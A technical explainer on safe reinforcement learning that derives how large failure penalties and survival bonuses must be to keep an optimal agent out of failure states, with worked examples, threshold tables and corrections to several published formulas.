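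The penalty for a violation depends on the agent's expected return. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a single violation at the 25% cap reduces the return from 100 to 75. The agent would still gain from the violation if it brought an immediate extra reward of more than 33.3, since 0.75 × 133.3 = 100. If the return were only 4, the violation would reduce it by 1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe soft limits as strong preferences and expect trained robots to break them occasionally.

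This method can backfire if rewards are negative, because multiplying by 1−δ also shrinks penalties. Suppose the robot gets 1 for its task but loses 3 for using too much power. Its total reward of −2 becomes −1.5 at δ = 0.25 and 0 at δ = 1. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that a robot often uses the most power when it also exceeds its torque or speed limits, so the power penalty shrinks just when it is needed.

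When the penalty shrinks, the task reward shrinks by the same proportion, so the violation doesn't always become worthwhile. The violation raises the return only if the current reward plus the discounted value of the future is negative. Making every reward non-negative prevents this. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace each penalty on a quantity x, such as power, with a reward proportional to e^(−x/μ), where μ sets the scale. This reward is largest when x is 0 and approaches 0 as x grows.

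Replacing a penalty on x with a reward of e^(−x/μ) also adds a survival bonus, because the reward equals a bonus of 1 minus a penalty of 1 − e^(−x/μ). At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100, so losing it when the episode ends acts as a penalty of 100, before any weighting. However, a robot can collect the full rewards for low power and smooth movement by standing still, so the task reward has to be large enough to make it move.

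In simulation, the trained robot placed its arm an average of 3.22 cm from the target and broke no hard limits. It spent up to ten times less time breaking soft limits than a robot trained without constraints.

Milosevic and colleagues show how a survival bonus can set the strength of such a constraint. The designer sets a minimum probability that the agent survives until the process stops, without a real or simulated termination for breaking limits. The standard way to enforce this minimum is to add the survival probability, times a multiplier, to the objective. This has the same effect as adding a constant to every reward, and a larger constant makes the agent value survival more. Writing an effort cost f as a reward of 1−f already includes a constant of 1, which was enough to train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles without adjusting a separate multiplier.

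A high survival probability doesn't limit the total number or size of violations. If each violation has a δ of 25%, later rewards keep only 5.6% of their original weight after ten violations, so an eleventh lowers the survival probability by 1.4 percentage points. Milosevic and colleagues prove that violations can add up to an arbitrarily large total while their measure of survival stays fixed. If the designer has a strict budget, for example for fuel, the agent needs to keep track of how much it has used.

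Sometimes a person decides when to stop the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis et al.) models a passenger who becomes more likely to stop a self-driving car as bad driving accumulates. The agent doesn't know what the passenger dislikes, so it estimates this from when the passenger does and doesn't intervene. It then uses the estimated chance of being allowed to continue as its discount factor for each step. In a driving game, this worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty whenever someone stopped the car.

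## How large must a penalty be to keep an optimal agent out of failure states?

Losing later rewards isn't always enough to deter an agent from failing, so designers often attach a penalty to failure states, the states they want the agent never to enter. A designer can calculate a penalty large enough for a whole range of tasks by knowing only the range of the rewards and how long an agent can put off an inevitable failure in those tasks.

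The calculation is simplest in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. There, an optimal agent fails only if failing yields at least as much return as avoiding failure. When outcomes are uncertain, even the most careful policy may sometimes fail, so the penalty must meet a different condition.

### Irrecoverable states

An agent can make failure unavoidable well before it happens. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is so close and moving so fast that it will, even if it brakes at once. This state is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a failure but every course of action from it leads to one. A state is recoverable if some course of action from it avoids failure forever.

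From a recoverable state, at least one action leads to another recoverable state. An agent that always picks such an action never fails. I will call any other action doomed, because it leads to a failure state or an irrecoverable one.

Checking a few steps ahead for failures isn't always enough to avoid actions that make failure inevitable. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a program that switches between a trusted controller and an untrusted one. In its example, one step under the untrusted controller leads to a state that looks harmless, but from there both controllers lead to failure. A rule that checks only the next state allows that step. Checking ten states ahead would rule it out, but would still allow a similar step if the path to failure were longer.

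In a small deterministic world with known rules, a designer can find all the irrecoverable states by working backwards from the failures, and then forbid the actions that lead to those states. Thomas and colleagues call safety "essentially trivial" in that case. Penalties are more useful when the world is too large for this or its rules are unknown. The designer then only has to recognise the failure states, because the Bellman equation carries the penalty back to the actions that lead to them.

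### Why the time to failure must be bounded

Discounting shrinks a penalty with each step of delay, so an agent that can put off failure for long enough can make any finite penalty negligible. Suppose a safe policy earns 0.9 per step forever, which is worth 90 at γ = 0.99. Another policy earns 1 per step for 700 steps and then fails, with a one-off penalty of 10,000. Discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, so the second policy is worth about 91 and the agent prefers it. A larger penalty would fix this case, but if the agent could delay failure for any number of steps, no finite penalty would always be large enough.

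The time to failure, T, is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. For the car, it can't exceed the time the car needs to stop.

In a deterministic world with finitely many states, T is finite because it can't exceed the number of irrecoverable states. An agent visits each of these states at most once. If it could return to one, it could repeat the loop forever without failing, so the state would not be irrecoverable.

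Continuous worlds may have no such limit on the time before an unavoidable failure. If a stick that nobody can steady doubles its tilt every second, it passes 64 degrees after 6 seconds from a tilt of 1 degree, and after about 16 seconds from a thousandth of a degree. Starting closer to upright always delays the fall further. Massiani and colleagues point out that smooth models of motion generally have this property, but argue that they are unrealistic at the boundary. A common model of walking implies that some robots can take arbitrarily many steps before an inevitable fall. In practice, they say, a robot that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Similarly, a good model of how honeybees slow down for landing implies that they never touch down, but bees do land because they extend their legs before reaching the surface.

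### Comparing the best doomed course with the worst safe one

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from the worst case, in which a path that leads to failure earns as much reward as possible beforehand and the safe path earns as little as possible. In their set-up, an agent that fails stays in the failure state and receives a reward of −c on every step, where c is the penalty.

After a safe action, the agent can stay in recoverable states forever. In the worst case it earns r_min on every step, so the action is worth at least the value floor,

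r_min/(1−γ).

After a doomed action, the agent earns at most r_max on each step before the failure. If it first receives the penalty n steps after choosing the action, its return is at most

r_max(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) − γⁿc/(1−γ).

The penalty is large enough if this is below the value floor. Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and collecting the terms in γⁿ gives

r_max − γⁿ(r_max + c) < r_min,

which rearranges to

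c > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max.

A later failure gives the agent more ordinary rewards and a smaller discounted penalty, so n must be the longest possible delay. Any c that satisfies the condition for that n also works for shorter delays.

Dividing by 1−γ gives the condition for the equivalent one-off penalty:

P > [(r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max]/(1−γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side equals 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γⁿ. The agent can earn at most 1 on each of the n steps before the failure, and the penalty has to cancel all of these rewards. Discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of γ for each step of delay, so canceling a reward of 1 earned ten steps earlier takes a penalty of 1/γ¹⁰, or about 1.11 at γ = 0.99.

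### Counting the steps

Thomas and colleagues set n equal to H, the time to failure. But they count H from when the agent enters the irrecoverable state. An agent that takes the doomed action at step 0 enters that state at step 1 and may not fail until step H+1, so the exponent should be H+1.

A small example shows that the published formula can give too small a penalty. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a safe action gives a reward of 0 forever. A doomed action gives a reward of 1 and leads to an irrecoverable state, which gives another reward of 1 and leads to failure, so H is 1. Under the published formula, any one-off penalty above 1.01 is enough. But with a penalty of 1.5, the doomed action has a discounted return of 1 + 0.99 − 0.98 × 1.5 = 0.52, so the optimal agent takes it and fails. The corrected formula gives 2.03, the penalty at which the two actions have equal returns.

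With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the published formula gives a one-off threshold of 10.6, and the corrected formula gives 11.7. The error is harmless if the designer overestimates H by at least one step, and Thomas and colleagues recommend a planning horizon longer than the true time to failure.

The correct exponent also depends on when the agent receives the penalty. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) repeats the published formula, but its agent receives −c on the step that leads into the failure state instead of one step later, so an exponent of H is correct for this version.

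### Every penalty above the threshold works

As mentioned earlier, Massiani and colleagues prove that a bounded time to failure guarantees a finite threshold, and that every penalty above it works.

Once the penalty is above the threshold, raising it further, even from 13 to 13 million, doesn't change the optimal policy in recoverable states, because safe policies never incur it. An agent that starts in an irrecoverable state can't avoid the penalty, so a very large one makes it give up almost any other reward to postpone failure.

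Their formula comes from a similar comparison, but starts from the irrecoverable state. The best possible value there is

r_max(1−γᵀ⁺¹)/(1−γ) − γᵀP.

A doomed action pays at most r_max and then leads to a state with at most this value. A safe action is still worth at least r_min/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and T = 10, with rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

1 + 0.99 × (10.47 − 0.904P) < 0,

so P has to exceed 12.7. This is 11.7 plus 1, because the proof allows the agent to receive an ordinary reward on the failing step as well as the penalty. The two thresholds always differ by exactly r_max.

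The table gives the corrected threshold for rewards between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to any entry gives the threshold of Massiani and colleagues.

| γ | T = 0 | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 21.9 | 2,146 | 418,000 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 15.2 | 254 | 3,536 | 2.9 × 10¹² |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 11.7 | 67.0 | 176 | 15,270 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 11.1 | 52.3 | 106 | 651 |

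Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.9 doubles the required penalty if failure follows within ten steps, but multiplies it by about 4,000 if the agent can delay failure by 100 steps.

These are worst-case figures. A task needs the full 11.7 only if the course that ends in failure gives the maximum reward on every step and the safe one gives the minimum forever. A designer who knows more about the task can use the full formula of Massiani and colleagues, which replaces the value floor with the lowest optimal value of any recoverable state. If that value is 5 instead of 0, their threshold falls from 12.7 to 7.2. If it is at least 11.5, the agent needs no penalty, because it already loses more future reward by failing than it can gain on the way to failure.

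The threshold depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. For rewards between −1 and 0, the corrected threshold at γ = 0.99 and T = 10 is 111.7 instead of 11.7. It is higher because failure spares the agent negative rewards that could otherwise continue forever, with a discounted total of up to 100 in magnitude.

### When the agent carries on after failing

So far, failure has ended the agent's ordinary rewards. If someone repairs the robot and it returns to work, it may earn r_max on every later step. Massiani and colleagues note that a finite threshold still exists but has to be larger. For a one-off penalty n steps after the action, the doomed course is now worth at most r_max/(1−γ) − γⁿP, so the condition becomes

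P > (r_max − r_min)/[(1−γ)γⁿ].

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 10, this again comes to 111.7. An agent that can continue after failing no longer risks losing up to 100 in later rewards, so the penalty has to replace that deterrent.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of this for non-negative rewards, with the total number of states as the exponent, so a designer doesn't have to estimate the time to failure. But the resulting penalty can be much larger than necessary. In a world with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is about 2.3 million, while 112 would be enough if failure always comes within 11 steps of the doomed action.

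Without discounting, a delayed penalty keeps its full size, so the threshold no longer grows exponentially. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which every run must end at a goal or in a failure. In deterministic worlds, its threshold is the reward range multiplied by the length of the longest possible run. The range must include 0, the reward after a run ends.

In the earlier task, the goal is 50 steps away, each step gives −0.1 and reaching the goal adds 1. Rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.9, so the threshold without discounting is 50. But the safe course has a return of −4, so any penalty above 4 keeps the agent from failing. This example disproves another claim by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, that a penalty below their threshold leaves the optimal policy unsafe whatever the rewards are.

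### Using values to recognise safe actions

When the penalty is above the threshold, every doomed action has a value below the floor and every safe action has a value at or above it. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and a one-off penalty of 20, doomed actions have values of at most −7.4 and safe actions have values of at least 0. An agent with accurate values can therefore tell whether an action is safe by checking whether its value is negative.

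The paper on runtime assurance applies the same test to a whole problem. If the paper's penalty is used and ordinary rewards are never negative, a safe policy exists exactly when the optimal value at the start is at least 0.

Thomas and colleagues extend the idea to an agent with an imperfect model of the world. For each action, the model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent calculates values as if the worst of them will occur. If the set always contains the true next state, these pessimistic values never exceed the true ones. So if some action has a pessimistic value at or above the floor, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe. If every action falls below the floor, the guarantee does not apply. That can happen even in a recoverable state, because an uncertain model may predict a disaster that could never occur. In their experiments, they averaged over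 several models instead, because assuming the worst made the agent explore too little.

### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues solve a simple example exactly. A robot drives along a shelf and breaks if it drives off the near end and hits the floor. Time is continuous, and a reward after time t has weight e^(−t/τ). The constant τ is the effective horizon, so a larger τ gives later rewards more weight.

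The rewards encourage the wrong behaviour. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it receives 0. It earns 1 per unit of time while falling. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and the fall takes 1.

Consider a robot at the near edge with τ = 1. If it drives to the far end, its discounted costs come to 1 − e⁻⁵ = 0.993. If it drives off, it earns 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.632 on the way down and then pays the penalty with a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.368. Staying on the shelf is better if

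0.632 − 0.368P < −0.993,

so P has to exceed about 4.4. The edge is where falling is most tempting, so a penalty above 4.4 keeps the robot on the shelf wherever it starts.

The threshold grows exponentially with the length of the fall. At τ = 1, it is 13.7 for a fall of 2 units and 295 for a fall of 5. Each extra τ of falling multiplies the sum of the threshold and τ by e, or about 2.7.

| τ | Threshold penalty |
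|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 |

An impatient robot needs a very large penalty because it heavily discounts what happens at the end of the fall. Increasing τ makes the robot more patient, which lowers the required penalty at first but also gives more weight to the reward lost by crossing the shelf. Beyond τ of about 1.5, this second effect is stronger and the required penalty rises again. It approaches 6, the sum of the undiscounted 5 lost by crossing and the 1 gained by falling.

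The rise is modest here because the robot can reach a place where it stops receiving negative rewards. In the worst case, the agent receives negative rewards forever even in safe states, and the threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards between −1 and 1 and T = 10, the corrected formula gives 53.7 at γ = 0.9, 50.3 at 0.95, 123 at 0.99 and 1,022 at 0.999. With rewards between 0 and 1, a higher γ always lowers the threshold, because the lower bound on value stays at 0.

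Penalising the robot sooner avoids the exponential growth. If the penalty were applied when the robot left the shelf instead of when it hit the floor, 1.63 would be enough for a fall of 1 unit, and 1.99 for a fall of 5. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier state when one irrecoverable state leads to another. But the designer then has to know which states are irrecoverable.

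### Which shaping rewards raise the threshold?

The shelf robot needs a penalty because it receives positive rewards on the way to failure and negative rewards while it is safe. Massiani and colleagues test these two problems separately with a simulated satellite. A thruster pushes the satellite towards or away from the planet, and the agent sets the thrust once a second. The satellite fails if its distance from the planet drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. The task is to hover at a distance of 10, and γ is 0.6.

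The most direct reward is 1 for hovering at the right distance and 0 everywhere else. The satellite can reach that point from every recoverable state but from no irrecoverable one, so an optimal agent stays safe even without a penalty. Designers often use denser rewards than this to speed up learning. Massiani and colleagues tried two and computed the smallest whole-number penalty that made each safe:

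- A reward of 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed, required a penalty of 111. The satellite could collect this reward while passing through too fast to stop.
- A cost of 1 for moving at a speed of 2 or more, plus a cost for using the thruster, required a penalty of 136. Some safe manoeuvres were now expensive enough to make failure look better.

Both penalties are around a hundred times the ordinary rewards, largely because γ is so low. At γ = 0.6, a penalty nine steps away is discounted to about 1% of its size, so it must be about 99 to cancel a reward of 1 received now.

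Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer can add positive rewards in recoverable states, or negative ones in irrecoverable states, without raising the threshold. The threshold can rise if the agent can collect positive rewards once failure is unavoidable, or has to take negative rewards to stay safe. The designer rarely knows the exact boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states, but may know some states that are clearly on one side. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the threshold as long as failure states have a potential of 0.

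Rewards can also be scaled using the agent's own estimate of the danger. Honari and colleagues train a second network to estimate q, the discounted probability of failure after an action. They multiply positive rewards by 1−λq and negative ones by λq, where λ is a constant. This shrinks positive rewards where failure is likely and negative ones where it is unlikely, which reduces both effects that raise the threshold. But it also changes the task. With λ = 1, an agent that is almost certainly safe receives almost no penalty for wasting time or energy, even if the designer had a good reason to include one.

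### Agents that choose partly at random

The threshold guarantees that a doomed action is never optimal, but some agents are designed to take suboptimal actions some of the time. The method of Thomas and colleagues builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing at random. Such an agent gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher values, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe.

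Suppose an agent has two actions and the doomed one is worth 1 less than the other. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the agent takes the doomed action about once in 22,000 choices. Over 1,000 such choices, it has a 4.4% chance of taking that action at least once. With a bonus weight of 1, it takes the doomed action 27% of the time. To keep the risk constant, the difference in value has to grow in proportion to the bonus weight.

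*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a finite threshold still exists for the agent's most likely action. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and then deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. The paper also notes that the minimum penalty grows exponentially with the length of the longest path through irrecoverable states.

The bonus also tends to keep the agent away from the edge of the recoverable region. Fewer actions are safe there, so the agent has less room to vary its choices and earns a smaller bonus. In one test, a simulated pendulum received its highest reward for leaning at 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold it, and a penalty of 90 for tipping beyond 90 degrees. The trained agents leaned towards the target but stopped where they could still recover. Agents trained with a larger bonus stayed closer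 to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances.

### If rewards have no upper limit

Every threshold so far depends on r_max. At γ = 0.99 and T = 10, raising the largest reward from 1 to 5 raises the corrected threshold from 11.7 to 58.4. Thomas and colleagues recalculate their penalty from the smallest and largest rewards the agent has received so far, so the current penalty can be too small if a much larger reward becomes available. No finite penalty is always enough if the rewards available on the way to an unavoidable failure have no upper limit, or if the rewards for staying safe have no lower limit.

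Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, illustrates this with a simulated helper that receives a reward of 3 for bringing water to someone who has asked for it. The helper can instead do its own task, but it then receives a penalty for neglecting the request. It prefers its own task when the reward for that task exceeds 3 plus the penalty. A penalty of 10 therefore works until the task's reward exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 works until it exceeds 1,003.

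Balogh's Proposition 1 covers an agent that subtracts a fixed penalty P from the value of every forbidden action and then picks the action with the highest result. The original values can be any numbers from −M to M. The agent is then guaranteed to pick a permitted action if and only if P is greater than 2M. In the worst case, the best permitted action is worth −M and a forbidden one is worth M. The penalty lowers the forbidden action's value to M − P, which is below −M only if P is greater than 2M. At exactly 2M, the two actions tie. If the values have no limit, no fixed penalty is large enough to guarantee a permitted choice.

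This agrees with the threshold for an agent that continues after failing. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100, so a penalty subtracted immediately must exceed 200. If the penalty comes 11 steps later, dividing by 0.99¹¹ raises the threshold to 223.

The proposition can require a larger penalty than necessary because it treats the values of different actions as independent. With γ = 0.95, if the helper's own task gives a reward of at most 10 per step, its values lie between 0 and 200, and allowing for every combination of values would require a penalty of 200. But the helper faces the same future whether or not it brings the water. The two choices differ in value by at most 7 before the penalty, so any penalty above 7 is enough.

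If the values are unbounded, the designer can compress them before applying the penalty. Balogh's example is equivalent to squeezing every value into the range between 0 and 1, keeping the values in the same order, and then subtracting 1 from the values of forbidden actions. Every forbidden action then scores below 0 and every permitted one above 0, however large the original values were.

Balogh chooses a veto, which removes forbidden actions before the agent compares values. A veto works for rewards of any size, but it has to rule out actions that lead to irrecoverable states as well as those that cause immediate harm. In one situation, the water is poisoned and the helper has two steps left to serve water. If it spends the first step on its own task, it harms nobody on that step but no longer has time to replace the water and then bring it. A veto that checks only for immediate harm allows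 this, and one step later every remaining option is harmful.

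## What changes when outcomes are uncertain or some risk is allowed?

In a deterministic world, a large enough penalty keeps an optimal agent out of every failure state it can avoid. When outcomes are uncertain, every action may carry some risk of failure. For example, a robot on a wet floor can fall on any path. The designer can then try to minimize the risk or keep it below some limit, but a fixed penalty is less reliable for either goal.

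### The gap in failure probability

Suppose the agent can fail at most once per run and pays a one-off penalty P when it does. The discounted visit count N is then a discounted failure probability, in which a failure after k steps has a weight of γᵏ. Let policy B be riskier than policy A, so that N_B = N_A + δ. By the earlier formula for the switching point, an optimal agent prefers A if

P > (V_B − V_A)/δ.

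The part of the risk that both policies share cancels out, so the penalty works only through the gap δ. In the worst case, B earns r_max on every step and A earns r_min, and their values before the penalty differ by (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ). A sufficient penalty is therefore any

P > (r_max − r_min)/[(1−γ)δ].

With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the penalty P must exceed 10,000. This threshold is the same whether the two discounted risks are 0 and 1% or 50% and 51%, because it depends only on their difference, δ. The deterministic threshold for an agent that continues after failing is the special case where A never fails and B always fails after n steps, so δ = γⁿ.

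No finite penalty is large enough for every δ. At P = 10,000, a gap of 0.001 makes the riskier policy's expected penalty only 10 larger than the safer policy's, while its ordinary rewards could be worth 100 more.

The threshold grows quickly in the delivery robot example. Suppose the long path now also has some risk of a fall on its second step. The short path still has a 5% risk on its second step, and γ is still 0.9.

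| Risk on the long path | Value of the long path before the penalty | Gap δ | Penalty above which the long path is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.29 | 0.045 | 28 |
| 4% | 7.00 | 0.009 | 172 |
| 4.9% | 6.93 | 0.0009 | 1,797 |
| 4.99% | 6.93 | 0.00009 | 18,042 |
| 5% | 6.93 | 0 | None |

The ledge is equally dangerous in every row. The threshold rises because the alternative gets worse.

Any single finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap between their discounted failure probabilities. A large enough finite penalty therefore makes every optimal policy minimise the discounted probability of failure. But to calculate that penalty, the designer has to know how often the competing policies fail. Minimising this probability can also mean accepting a guaranteed failure far in the future.

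A perfectly safe alternative doesn't solve the problem. If the long path has no risk and the robot slips on the ledge only once in 1,000 crossings, the threshold is 1,890 instead of 28. Massiani and colleagues proved their threshold theorem for deterministic worlds, but they expect it to extend to worlds with disturbances as long as the agent can always stay safe. If the disturbances are random, the designer would also need a lower limit on the probability of failure after an unsafe choice, because otherwise the agent could find risks too small for the penalty to deter.

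When no policy is completely safe, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance, because raising the penalty can always make the agent give up more return for a slightly lower risk. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000,000 makes it worth giving up an entire return of 100 to lower the discounted failure probability by just over 0.0001. Whether that is a good trade depends on the failure, and the designer may not have intended it.

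### A formula that needs a gap

Thomas and colleagues sketch in an appendix how to extend their penalty formula to uncertain outcomes, and leave experiments to future work. They choose a risk level p and call an action p-safe if some policy can follow it such that the probability of ever failing is less than p. Any other action is p-irrecoverable. They then assume that after a p-irrecoverable action, the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does.

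The derivation again compares a worst case with a best case. A p-safe action leads to failure with probability at most p, and at worst the failure is immediate. With a penalty of c on every step after failure, the action is worth at least

[−pc + (1−p)r_min]/(1−γ).

A p-irrecoverable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and at best the agent earns r_max on every step before that. With the remaining probability it earns r_max forever. The safe action is better for certain if

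c(qγᴴ − p) > r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1−p)r_min.

The paper derives its main condition on c by dividing an inequality by qγᴴ − p. That preserves the direction of the inequality only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but the same appendix notes that q can't exceed p. Since γᴴ is below 1, qγᴴ − p is negative, and dividing by it should have reversed the inequality.

Meeting the conditions on c does not always prevent the optimal agent from taking a p-irrecoverable action. Suppose p and q are both 0.1, H is 10, γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The main condition then requires c to be above −95, and a second condition in the appendix requires it to be above 1.24. A c of 1.3, equivalent to a one-off penalty of 130, satisfies both. Now suppose one action fails on the next step with probability 9.99% and otherwise earns 0 forever, while another fails with probability 10% and otherwise earns 1 forever.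 The optimal agent takes the second action, which is p-irrecoverable and worth about 77, over the first, which is p-safe and worth about −13.

The formula can work if we assume a gap between the failure probabilities of safer and more dangerous actions, which is another form of the gap δ. q can't exceed p if some action has a lowest possible failure probability of exactly p, but it can if every action is either clearly safer or clearly more dangerous than that. With q = 0.6 and the other numbers as before, the formula gives a one-off penalty of 86 for p = 0.01, 1,073 for p = 0.5 and about 17,400 for p = 0.54. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches qγᴴ, which is 0.543 here.

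### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also derive a penalty for uncertain worlds, in tasks without discounting where every run must end at a goal or in a failure. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in a failure from every state, so a safe policy may still fail often. Their 2023 formula for a sufficient penalty, which they named the Minmax penalty, uses two properties of the environment:

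- The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end.
- The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. The controllability is the smallest difference over all pairs.

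The penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is larger. This has the same form as the discounted result, with the diameter in place of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) and the controllability in place of δ.

Taken literally, the definition of controllability is too strict. If two policies differ only in a choice that doesn't affect safety, their difference in safety is 0. The controllability of the whole environment is then also 0, and the formula divides by zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their example by counting only the "relevant" policies. In general, the definition has to take the smallest difference over only those pairs of policies that differ in safety.

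Their example is a small chain of states. From the start, a cautious action leads to a middle state and a reckless one leads to a failure state, but with some slip probability each action has the other's result. From the middle state, each attempt to reach the goal succeeds unless the agent slips and stays where it is. Every step has a reward of −1, except a step into the failure state, which has a reward of −P.

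From the middle state, the agent needs 1/(1 − slip) attempts on average to reach the goal. The average total penalty for reaching the goal through the middle state is therefore 1 + 1/(1 − slip), while the penalty for failing is P. The cautious action makes reaching the goal this way more likely as long as the slip probability is below one half, so it is optimal when P is greater than 1 + 1/(1 − slip). With a slip probability of 0.25, this threshold is 2.33.

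In the formula, the diameter is 2, the reward range is 1 (counting the reward of 0 after the end) and the controllability is 1 − 2 × the slip probability. With a slip probability of 0.25, the formula gives 4.

| Slip probability | True threshold, −1 per step | True threshold, worst rewards from −1 to 0 | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 4 |
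| 0.4 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 27.5 | 100 |

The formula's penalty is always large enough here. A penalty of 2, based on the diameter alone, is too small for every slip probability above 0 in the table. This agrees with a test by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, in which leaving out the controllability gave the worst results.

The third column shows why controllability matters. When every step gives the same reward, the reckless action's advantage in ordinary reward shrinks as the two actions become closer in safety, and the threshold stays below 3. But if the reward is 0 instead of −1 when a reckless action leads to the middle state, some of that advantage remains even when the two actions are almost equally dangerous, so the threshold grows without limit as the slip probability approaches one half.

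### Is a smaller penalty always unsafe?

According to the second half of the 2023 theorem, any penalty below the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The earlier task with a distant goal is a counterexample, and so is the chain. With a slip probability of 0.25 and a reward of −1 per step, every penalty between 2.33 and 4 gives a safe optimal policy in the chain.

The error is larger when the rewards already favour the safe goal. Suppose reaching the goal in the chain earns 10. With a slip probability of 0.25, the agent's expected total is 8.67 if its first step takes it to the middle state, and 0 if it fails without a penalty. It therefore takes the cautious action at any penalty, including none. The reward range is now 11, so the Minmax penalty is 44, and the theorem wrongly predicts an unsafe policy for every penalty below 44.

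The formula can also give a larger penalty than is needed for safety across every reward function in the range. In the third column of the table, the formula gives 4, but 2.83 is enough even in the worst case. Comparing worst cases can prove that a penalty is large enough, but the penalty may be larger than necessary because the worst cases for the diameter, the rewards and the controllability may not all occur in the same task.

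Later versions dropped the exact formula. In a 2024 workshop poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues redefined the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards. They used the diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above, and reported that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far during training, without dividing by the controllability. If the estimates are correct and include no penalties, this difference is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ) in a discounted task. That is the sufficient size for δ = 1, so the penalty isn't guaranteed to be large enough where the gap is small.

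### Can any penalty at all be enough?

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) state a theorem that would make the penalty's size irrelevant. They attach a safeguard to the task, a small program that tracks the run and detects when the agent breaks a safety rule. The rule can depend on history. For example, it can allow the agent to touch lava only after it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench. After a violation, the safeguard can never return to a safe condition, and the agent receives the penalty reward instead of the task reward from then on.

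According to the theorem, if a safe policy exists and the penalty reward is lower than the task reward by any amount, every optimal policy maximises the probability of never breaking the rule. If this were true, a penalty reward of −0.01 would work as well as one of −10,000.

The proof takes the return of every safe run to be (task reward)/(1−γ) and the return of every unsafe run to be (penalty reward)/(1−γ). The first expression assumes that the task reward is the same on every step. The second assumes that the penalty reward is also constant and starts on the first step, even when the violation happens later.

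The theorem is false without these assumptions. Suppose an agent can either follow the rule forever and receive 0 on every step, or receive 1 on each of ten steps, then break the rule and receive −0.01 on every later step. The penalty reward is lower than every task reward. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of the ten rewards is 9.56 and that of the penalties is −0.90, so the optimal agent breaks the rule.

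The theorem does hold if the task reward is constant and some policy never breaks the rule. All policies then receive the same reward until a violation, so even a tiny penalty makes only the policies that never break the rule optimal. If the task reward is constant but every policy has some risk, the optimal policy minimises the discounted probability of a violation, which can differ from the undiscounted probability.

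Not all of the experiments by Omi and colleagues meet the condition of a constant reward. In their test with the shooting game Doom, the agent earned rewards for picking up items and damaging an enemy. Their agents broke the rules less often than the alternatives tested, but the theorem can't explain why.

### Putting safety first without a penalty

Since no penalty works for every gap, a designer who wants the lowest possible risk can rank policies by risk and use reward only to break ties. Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* proposes a rule of this kind for planning problems with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can't reach its goal. Among the policies most likely to reach the goal, the rule selects the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

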